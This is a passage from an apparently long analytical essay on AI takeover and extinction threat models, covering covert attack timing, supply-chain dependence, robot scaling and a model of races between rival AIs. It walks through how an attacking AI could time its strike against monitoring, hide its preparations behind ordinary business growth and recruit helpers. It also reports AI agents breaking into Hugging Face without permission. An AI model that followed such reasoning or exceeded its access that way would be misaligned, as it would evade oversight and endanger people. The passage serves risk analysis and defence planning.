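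Their favourite example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a careful thinker did not need to wait for the eclipse. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes a much stronger claim that Yudkowsky made in 2008, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. But considering a theory is much easier than knowing it is true, and three frames would fit a vast number of other theories equally well.

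An AI could learn the basic laws of physics from a textbook, but those laws would not tell it everything about a new machine, because predicting how billions of atoms will behave together can take an impractical amount of computing. Einstein also had one simple theory to find and centuries of precise observations to check it against, whereas an inventor of microscopic machines would have to get many separate details right with no earlier machines to study. The essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that most of the necessary data would be specific to that technology, so an AI could not collect them by running unrelated experiments that looked innocent. It concludes that an AI could eventually succeed, if the machines are possible at all, but that the AI's operators could probably delay it by years with some cooperation from the rest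 of the world.

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long a particular technology would take to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes this criticism of predictions such as Cotra's that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Researchers have studied how capable the AIs might become much more closely than how difficult the technology would be. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time. This does not require predicting how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AIs with the abilities of human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. A negative result would be less conclusive, since cleverer AIs might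 still succeed, but it would show which abilities the argument depended on.

The method has some past successes. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it, and he did so without knowing who would build one. Epoch AI warns that it picked its examples to make the point, and that the method might look less reliable if the failures were included. A calculation can also show that something is possible without showing that it will happen soon, and an attacker would have trouble staying hidden for as long as 41 years.

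Manufacturing would further delay an attack that relied on large machines. Turning a thousand of them into a million would take ten doublings, or ten months if each doubling took a month and a decade if each took a year. Epoch AI describes an estimate by Damon Binder that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power system in weeks. That suggests physical growth can be much faster than we are used to, but only after the robots exist. Human industry would have to supply the first factories, and its suppliers and construction crews work at human speed. The machines would then have to travel to wherever people lived. An invention that copied itself from common materials could avoid much of this delay, which is one reason the sudden-strike argument depends so heavily on one.

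### Speed against certainty

An agent planning a secret attack would have to choose when to begin. Preparing for longer would let it improve its weapons and find more of the people it might otherwise miss, but it would also give humans more time to notice missing money, strange purchases or an AI that was not doing its job. The best time to attack would depend on how quickly preparation improved the agent's chances and how likely it was to be discovered.

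The table gives an invented example. The second column is the chance that an attack would work if the agent reached that point undiscovered. The other columns multiply this by the chance of staying hidden until then, assuming a 2% or 5% risk of discovery each month.

| Months of preparation | Chance that an undiscovered attack works | Overall chance, 2% monthly risk | Overall chance, 5% monthly risk |
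|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| 24 | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| 36 | 80% | 39% | 13% |
| 60 | 95% | 28% | 4% |

Of the four dates, the agent's best choice is to attack after three years if the monthly risk is 2%, and after two years if it is 5%. Closer monitoring cuts its best chance of success from 39% to 18% and leads it to attack earlier, with a less reliable weapon. Such an attack would be more likely to fail, but it might still kill a great many people. Rivals could have a similar effect if they gave the agent a reason to hurry.

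Real discovery would be less clear-cut. Investigators might blame human criminals, as they do in the Sable story, or disagree about what they had found. Karnofsky thinks that an AI headquarters could become strong enough to deter an attack while its full purpose was still ambiguous. Discovery would then slow the agent down without stopping it. Exposure would also matter less if the agent could take control first. Once nobody could resist, it could wait as long as it liked for a method that would kill everyone. An agent that could do this would have a strong reason to, unless it expected to lose control again or cared a great deal about getting what it wanted soon.

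### What AI systems can do now

All of these routes require an AI to influence people and break into computers. Researchers have measured both abilities. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people take part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

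Both experiments measured changes of opinion after a conversation, but helping an attacker might mean breaking the law, keeping a secret for months and ignoring colleagues' doubts. An AI could look for the few people most willing to do this, so it would not have to persuade the average person. If one person in 10,000 would help, an AI that approached a million people would find about 100 helpers. Any of the other 999,900 might report it. The AI could reduce this risk by hiding the purpose of the work, but then it would have to keep a growing number of people from discovering that purpose by sharing what they knew.

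AI agents have shown that they can hack, both in tests and in a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require an expert with more than ten years' experience. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission, which shows that an AI may not stay within the systems its developer meant it to use.

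Controlling the world's armed forces or factories would be much harder than breaking into one technology company. An attacker would have to enter many separate systems, some with no connection to the internet, and keep its access while their owners looked for it. The Hugging Face agents did not stay hidden for long, since METR published its account of the attack the following month. A superintelligent agent might do much better, and results from weaker systems set no upper limit on what it could achieve. Those results make the early steps of a takeover more believable than they were a few years ago. They are much weaker evidence about the later steps, because none of these evaluations measured how quickly an AI could turn a new design into working machines.

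## Whether the attacker could survive without people

An attack that killed everyone would also kill the people who run power stations, make computer chips and repair data centres. In response to Yudkowsky's sudden-strike scenario, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that did this today would be committing murder-suicide, because its own machines would soon stop working. This argument applies even if the attack leaves no survivors to pursue, unlike RAND's requirement that an AI carry on without people.

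### What keeps an AI running

The attacker's most urgent need would be electricity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the demand of a large AI data centre at tens to hundreds of megawatts, and these centres also need cooling, water and fast network links. Most of that power comes from a grid that people operate. When its parts break, the replacements come from factories that also depend on people. If everyone died, the grid would probably fail long before the chips wore out.

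The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several stages of that chain, none of which can substitute for another. The Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan is central to making and packaging the chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. An AI that seized a Taiwanese chip factory intact would still need the other stages to keep the factory running.

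Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is in engineers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discuss what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

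An AI's dependence on this chain could shrink. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that if capable systems come to need much less computing power, they will be no more dependent on special hardware than ordinary software is. A superintelligent agent that could run on household computers would have a huge supply of replacement machines, though it would still need electricity.

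### Ways around the problem

AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligent agent might work out from theory how to run all this, but argues that the agent could not be confident until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still could not repair a chip-making machine.

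Cotra thinks AI systems could learn these skills fairly quickly. Companies would profit from training them on the know-how of chip workers, and more general systems could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. One reader of the LessWrong version of the same essay, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, thought an AI that could see and handle things as well as people do could probably recover any human knowledge. That may be right, but an AI that learned by trial and error after the attack would need its existing chips and power to last until it succeeded.

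The AI could instead practise supporting itself before attacking. AI Impacts replies that humans would detect this much more easily than a hidden motive, because a chip factory is hard to conceal. But the AI may not need to hide this, because its owners may ask it to do the same work. Cotra, in a January 2026 essay on self-sufficient AI, expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it.

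An AI that lacked the skills to run its supply chain might persuade or force skilled workers to run it. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than recruiting a few helpers, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant workers, across many countries. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and says that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become a serious concern if that number fell to thousands or hundreds. An AI could gain control of the world this way, but relying on living workers would delay extinction until it could replace them.

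Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an agent without long-term goals would also have much less reason to gather resources and remove threats, which are the usual explanations for why an AI would kill people. This is a good reply to the standard argument, but it doesn't cover every dangerous agent. An AI might want humanity dead as an end in itself, or want something it could finish before its power ran out. Even an agent with long-term goals might attack if it expected humans to shut it down the next day, since a small chance of surviving alone would be better than none.

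An AI could also destroy itself by mistake. Another reader of the LessWrong version compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the reader's example, a system not much better than today's seizes computers, communications and power, and does enormous damage without accounting for the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is available to do it. A system this careless seems unlikely to reach every isolated settlement, so the example is more convincing as a catastrophe than as extinction.

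### Planning from the AI's side

A reader complained on AI Impacts' site that its essay leaves out obvious partial remedies because it never approaches the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. The reader suggested considering what someone with the kind of influence that people might soon give an AI, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do to help an AI run without humans. The finance chief could buy spare chips and solar panels, invest in robotics, and pay engineers to write down what they know. None of this would make an AI self-sufficient, but each step would let it keep running longer after an attack.

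The criticism is fair, and it changes what the attacker needs. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died, which includes mining the raw materials and building the chip factories. An attacker could start with less if its supplies lasted until it had built the rest.

Suppose an AI has 10 million chips when everyone dies, and that each chip lasts six years. If their ages are evenly spread, the average chip has three years left. An AI that ran them all would lose half within three years and the rest within six. But if it needed to run only a million at a time, and chips did not age while switched off, the same stock would last about 30 years.

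The AI would also need robots. Suppose 20 million robots could do the work that now takes tens of millions of people, and that the robots it already has can build more. The table shows how long it would take to reach 20 million.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 200,000 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
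| 2 million | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

If it started with 20,000 robots and doubled them every year, an AI that ran all its chips would lose the last of them four years before it had enough robots. If it started with two million, it would have enough while almost half its chips still worked. An AI that needed only a million chips would have enough robots in time in every case. So the amount of computing power an AI needs could matter as much as the number of robots it starts with.

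These figures are too generous to the AI in assuming that the robots multiply from the first day. Twenty thousand robots could not run every mine, smelter and factory that supplies robot parts, so they would have to scavenge at first, while also keeping the power on. But the figures are also too strict, because the AI could loot every data centre and rooftop solar panel on Earth, and it might build a smaller, simpler chip industry than the one humans left behind.

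The outcome depends on quantities that are all unknown, including how many workers the chain needs, how little computing a superintelligent agent could run on, how long carefully treated chips last, and how long it would take to rediscover knowledge that nobody wrote down. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Her figure of tens of millions is a guess.

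### Robots in 2025 and 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates how many robots the world makes and how fast output is growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
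| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The largest numbers are the least relevant here because most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Humanoids are closer to what an AI would need, but most cannot yet do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore warn against relying on the six-month doubling time.

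Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly the AI that controls them, in which case better AI could make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have fine control and a sense of touch that robots lack, and a person can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. In Lee's experience, physical technology also spreads slowly even when it works. He saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed about to become widespread, but they were still uncommon six years later.

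Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple hooks that have no sense of touch. He thinks the missing part is a skilled controller. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do a lot, but people operated those devices and could fix them when they broke. An AI that had killed everyone would need robots that could repair other robots using robot-made parts.

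These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Both would watch how many humanoid robots factories produce and how well the robots work. Lee would pay particular attention to what they cost to buy and repair.

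### How quickly a robot economy could grow

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although Western companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The entire present supply would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

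They assume that ordinary human managers and workers run everything, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Binder studies the later stage, when robots can do all the physical work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If machines replaced every worker, nearly all output could go into building more machines, and he finds that production could double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years.

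Binder assumes no new technology, which probably makes his estimate too low for an economy run by superintelligent agents. But even assuming AI that can already do all human cognitive work, he thinks building up from today's few robots would take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

His answer to one common objection shows how much harder growth would be after an extinction. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, he argues, the people who had been doing those tasks could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If everyone were dead, nobody could do the remaining task. An economy that was 95% automated might then be close to collapse, even though it might have been close to an industrial explosion while people were alive.

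Others expect much faster growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that a wealthy company with superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots. At first it would hire millions of unskilled people, and the AI would coach them through each task by phone. He thinks that once robots did most of the work, the economy could in principle double every few weeks, or possibly every few hours. His reasoning is that grass can double in weeks and algae in hours with little more than sunlight and water.

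Kokotajlo calls this an upper bound and does not expect growth to start that fast. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, also uses biology to suggest that robot populations could at best double in days or weeks, though one reader objected that a superintelligence might do better than evolution. Living things show that copying this fast is physically possible, but they can reproduce without making computer chips, and nobody has built a machine that grows like grass. An AI that could build one would solve most of its supply problems at once, so the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's sudden strike might both kill humanity and replace its industry.

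### How long dependence protects people

An AI that cares about the long run has a strong reason to keep its supply chain working until it can replace the people in it. That dependence would protect humanity from extinction only until the AI could manage alone. A reader's comment on *One does not simply replace the humans* describes an unfriendly AI that cooperates with people while checking at every step whether it is self-sufficient enough to stop. Such an AI might spend years helping to build robots and then kill everyone in a week.

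This also makes AI Impacts' argument less reassuring about superintelligence. One LessWrong reader pointed out that an agent able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have foreseen the supply problem and solved it first. The argument is much stronger against the idea that an AI would strike as soon as it was clever enough to design a weapon.

An AI that still depended on people would not need all of them, so its dependence would also protect most people less than it might seem. If it needed 20 million workers, that would be about one person in 400. Counting the farmers, doctors and others needed to support those workers would raise the total, but it could still be a small part of humanity. The AI might still avoid a mass killing because it would disrupt its supplies.

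Industry on this scale would be hard to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* guesses that an AI in control of one country might build what it needed in around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. That is much faster than the estimates above. But the robots and factories would have to grow to something like the size of the world economy, and other countries might attack if they noticed, so even an AI this fast would be exposed to attack throughout that year.

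However, people could see the factories and not think they were dangerous. If companies are automating chip production because it is profitable, an AI's preparations to survive without people would look much like a successful business expanding. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. The AI might be unsure too, and waiting until it was certain would give other developers more time to build AI systems that would be worse off if humanity died.

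## Whether a rival could block the attack in time

A rival AI that wanted humanity to survive would be little help if its defences were ready a week after the attack. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a race between two agents. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model uses only a few durations, and people often disagree about whether rivals would help because they estimate those durations differently.

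### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has two agents that can plan, seek power and improve themselves. Each goes through a takeoff of the same length, which begins when the agent comes into existence and ends when it is free to pursue its own goals and able to prepare an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack, and the follower prepares a defence. An attack is anything that would permanently disempower the other agent if that agent had no defence.

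If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower starts late, so its defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The leader wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack time < lag + defence time.

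A takeoff of one week therefore gives the same result as a takeoff of ten years, as long as the other durations stay the same. Those durations might change, since a slow takeoff could give others more time to copy the leader. The leader's and follower's takeoffs also have to be equally long. If the follower's takes a month longer, that month adds to its lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that making an AI safe might leave it slightly less capable than an unsafe one, in which case the AI most likely to protect people could also be the slower one.

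In this model, the attacker has the advantage. If both agents need 20 days to prepare and the follower starts one day late, the leader strikes a day before the defence is ready and wins outright. To survive, the follower must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by more than the lag. If the lag is longer than the time needed to prepare the attack, no defence is fast enough. If defence takes longer to prepare than attack, the follower loses even with no lag, so two equally capable agents would not necessarily be safe from each other.

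These rules allow a rough estimate without exact durations. In one of the paper's examples, someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time. They give a 92% probability that the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, in which case the leader wins. In the other 8% of cases, the attack time is the longest of the three, but the leader still wins if the lag and the defence time together exceed it. The leader's chance of winning is therefore at least 92%.

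Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that both agents know who is ahead, act as soon as they can, act only once and never bargain. They assume, too, that a finished defence always works. Later in the paper, they let the agents weigh what they would gain or lose by attacking, and they add more agents.

### Two numerical cases

The paper gives two examples with uncertain durations. Standard deviations are in brackets, and the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within one standard deviation of the mean. The paper gives no units, but we can read the numbers as days.

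| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.3% |

These results come from calculating a margin, which is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time. The leader wins if the margin is above zero. If the three durations are independent and normally distributed, the margin is also normally distributed, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances.

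With a lag of 60 days, the margin averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The leader would lose only if the margin fell 17 standard deviations below its average, which is practically impossible.

With a lag of 15 days and a much slower attack, the calculation is:

Average margin: 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days

Standard deviation: √(9 + 1 + 9) = √19 ≈ 4.36 days

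Distance from the average to zero: 12 ÷ 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations

The leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning, because a normally distributed quantity is more than 2.75 standard deviations above its average about that often. On average, the follower's defence is ready 12 days early.

The 0.3% figure depends heavily on how precisely we know the durations. Doubling all three standard deviations raises the leader's chance to about 8%, and tripling them, to about 18%. Nobody can predict to within a few days how long a superintelligent agent would need to prepare an attack, so these numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

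Another of the paper's examples shows how a shortage of resources can help the follower. If attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the leader wins by one day. If a shortage makes both preparations take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, and the follower survives. By the same arithmetic, faster agents help the leader. Halving both original preparation times means the attack takes 50 days and the defence is ready after 25 + 51 = 76, so the leader wins by 26 days, even though defence still takes half as long as attack. The lag doesn't shrink when the agents work faster, because it depends on when developers built them.

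### Whether attacking is easier than defending

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that it will favour attackers, mainly because it often does in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds just a few of a program's many flaws, they probably won't find the same ones.

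This advantage can disappear when both sides work harder. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model a program with a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds some of the flaws at random, and the attacker can use any it finds that the defender misses. The table shows the average result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that the attacker can use |
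|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its troops on the gaps in a thin defensive line, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

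This weakens the case that attackers would have the advantage in a conflict between superintelligent agents, which would probably search software much more thoroughly than people can. But the flaw model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. A defender that kept changing its software would have to find flaws faster than it created them. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

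In some kinds of conflict, more effort by both sides might never favour the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target. About 10 of 100 missiles would get through, or about 100 of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Their analysis leaves attacks with pathogens to future work. This gap matters here because RAND could not rule out extinction through disease.

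The essay *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offense and defense. Few people might die in a period when attacking was easy, for instance, if everyone was too afraid of retaliation to start a war. The essay is a reply to the writer Tabarrok, who argued that the balance hardly changes because long-run death rates in conflict have no apparent trend. A long-run average also includes periods when attackers were ahead and defenders later caught up, but nobody could catch up after human extinction.

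### How quickly advances spread

The lag depends on how quickly one developer's advances reach the others. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few deep insights that would let its AI improve itself and leave everyone else far behind. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, whose output multiplies once each reaction sets off more than one other. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily use each other's improvements.

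Hanson thought that intelligence depends on a huge number of separate methods and pieces of knowledge, few of which matter much alone. He expected that no project would develop them all itself, so projects would buy from and copy one another, as companies do now. The industrial revolution fits his view, because Britain gained a great deal by industrialising first, but its lead didn't last once other countries adopted its methods.

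The lag should be short if Hanson is right, but it could easily be longer than the attack if Yudkowsky is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the gaps between projects to be smaller if there are more projects, but larger if capabilities jump suddenly.

AI development since 2008 has looked more like what Hanson described. Several companies sell broadly similar systems and often overtake each other. But Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about what would happen once an AI did most of the work of improving itself, and we can learn little about that stage from the public record of competing products.

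### Gaps between developers in 2026

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI ability into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days. The Decoder notes that the difference partly reflects how exceptional GPT-4 was when it came out, along with fiercer competition since then.

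A company often overtakes its own older model, though, so seven weeks is not the lag between rivals. According to Epoch AI's published scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But Anthropic nearly caught up with Claude Fable 5, which was released 47 days after OpenAI's leading model and scored only 0.3 points lower.

The table compares five developers' best scores in that edition of the index. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and the last column uses that rate to convert points into months.

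| Developer | Best score, June 2026 | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 |

These gaps are imprecise. In a slightly earlier edition from Epoch AI, the same Google model was only 2.7 points, or about two months, behind the same OpenAI model.

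Other comparisons give gaps of several months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, or six on a stricter test. Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers cannot see in advance.

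If the lag between superintelligent agents were similar, it might be from a few weeks to about a year. The table adds each of three possible lags to each of three possible defence times. The leader wins if it can prepare its attack in less than that total.

| Lag | Defence takes 1 month | Defence takes 6 months | Defence takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 months | 8 months | 26 months |
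| 7 months | 8 months | 13 months | 31 months |
| 14 months | 15 months | 20 months | 38 months |

A leader that needed several years to build factories and robots would lose to any of the rivals in the table, while one that could strike within weeks would beat all of them, even with a lag of only two months. Between these extremes, the result would often depend more on the defence time than on the lag. We have reasonable data on the current gaps between developers, but nobody has measured how long a superintelligent agent would need to prepare an attack or a defence.

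### Leads that outsiders cannot see

A developer's best model may not be public. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index covers only models with enough public test results.

Holding a model back hides part of a lead only if the leader waits longer than its rival does. Suppose a follower releases an equally good model two months after the leader. If the leader had finished its model four months before releasing it, and the follower only one month before, the real lag is five months. A company might delay its strongest model the most because it thinks that model is dangerous, so release dates could be most misleading when the danger is greatest. The agent might also act before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during testing.

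A lead could also grow if AI systems speed up their own development. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom in which an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. At that point, the nearest rival, if it started six months later, would still be three months away from the crossover point.

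The rival in this example stays six months behind, so in the simple Lag-Attack-Defense model the leader's acceleration affects the result only if it changes the attack time or the defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this is because a finished defence always works in their model, however strong the attacker is. They leave open whether real conflicts between AIs would work this way. If relative strength matters, the same lag becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. An agent with a three-month lead is about 19% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

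The leader might also lengthen the lag by keeping its methods secret, buying scarce chips or sabotaging other projects. A follower could remove most of the lag at once by stealing the leader's model, but a copy of the attacker might share its goals and therefore not be a rival.

### Protecting itself and protecting people

The follower in this model defends itself, not humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model suits conflicts between AIs and humans. They see no natural way to define a takeoff or a lag for humans. They also took from cybersecurity the assumption that one finished defence stops all later attacks, but they think disempowering humanity would probably be more like a conventional war.

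An AI would probably be much easier to protect than a human population. It could repair its software quickly and keep copies of itself in many places, and it would survive if a single working copy did. People cannot be backed up, and they need food, water and air wherever they live. Even an AI that found nearly every flaw in its own software could hardly close every route by which an attack might reach eight billion people. To protect them, it would also need governments to let it build defences on their territory, and those governments might not trust it.

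However, a rival would not have to save everyone to prevent extinction. If about 5,000 people are enough for recovery, a few well-supplied refuges holding 10,000 in total might be sufficient, though billions of people could still die.

The numbers in this example are invented. The leader can attack humanity on day 120. A rival needs 40 days to protect itself, 80 to prepare refuges and 400 to protect most people. The table shows when each defence would be ready.

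| Rival's lag | Rival protected | Refuges ready | Most people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 70 | day 110 | day 430 |
| 60 days | day 100 | day 140 | day 460 |
| 90 days | day 130 | day 170 | day 490 |

With a lag of 30 days, the rival and the people in the refuges survive. At 90 days, neither defence is ready in time. At 60 days, the rival can protect itself but not the refuges, so two powerful agents could remain in a world without humans. In the original model, this outcome would count as a successful defence.

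The rival may also find out about the danger late. It can strengthen its own security without knowing what the leader plans, but it may have to identify a new weapon before it can protect people from that weapon. In that case, each day the leader keeps its plan secret has the same effect as an extra day of lag.

A rival could instead try to disable the leader before the leader attacks, which would protect everyone at once. Humans would then benefit if attacking were easier than defending. But the rival would still be behind. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a rival's attack on a leader that is preparing a defence works only if the time by which the rival lags, plus the time it needs to attack, is shorter than the time the leader needs to prepare its defence.

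A rival that still needed human workers would have another reason to stop an attacker that didn't, because the rival would eventually shut down if humanity were killed. The rival would have to protect at least its own workers and the people who supplied them, which might be enough people for humanity to recover.

Some of this work could start before any superintelligent agent exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that developers give defenders a head start by finding and fixing security flaws. Governments could also build refuges, store food and watch for disease outbreaks. In the example above, if half the work on the refuges were done beforehand, they would be ready by day 100 with a 60-day lag, and the people inside would survive.

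## How the danger changes as the number of agents grows

An attacker that wants to rule the world has to defeat every rival that could stop it, so each extra rival lowers its chances. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance against each rival | 1 rival | 5 rivals | 10 rivals | 20 rivals |
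|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Numbers help most against an attacker with a modest advantage. One that is almost certain to beat any single rival will probably beat ten.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion when they add more agents to their Lag-Attack-Defense model. The leader now has to prepare an attack on each rival before that rival finishes its defence, so its deadline is the day the first rival will be ready. They also expect each attack to take longer to prepare, because the leader has to divide its resources. Suppose the leader can prepare an attack on one rival in 20 days and wins because that rival's defence won't be ready until day 25. If it splits its effort equally between two such rivals, each attack takes 40 days to prepare and both rivals survive.

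The leader would still win if one attack worked on both rivals. Agents that use the same chips or software, or that started as copies of one model, might share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ten rivals in the first example are so alike that they all survive or all fall. The attacker's chance of success is then halfway between 90% and 35%, or about 62%. If they are certain to be that alike, the chance is 90%, and the other nine rivals do not reduce it. The 700 or so agents that broke into Hugging Face all came from one developer, so they would not count as 700 independent rivals.

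Killing humanity may also require defeating fewer rivals than ruling the world would, because the attacker only has to get past those that would try to protect people and could do so in time. If two of the ten fit that description, its chance of getting past both is 0.9^2, or 81%.

### Not knowing who is ahead

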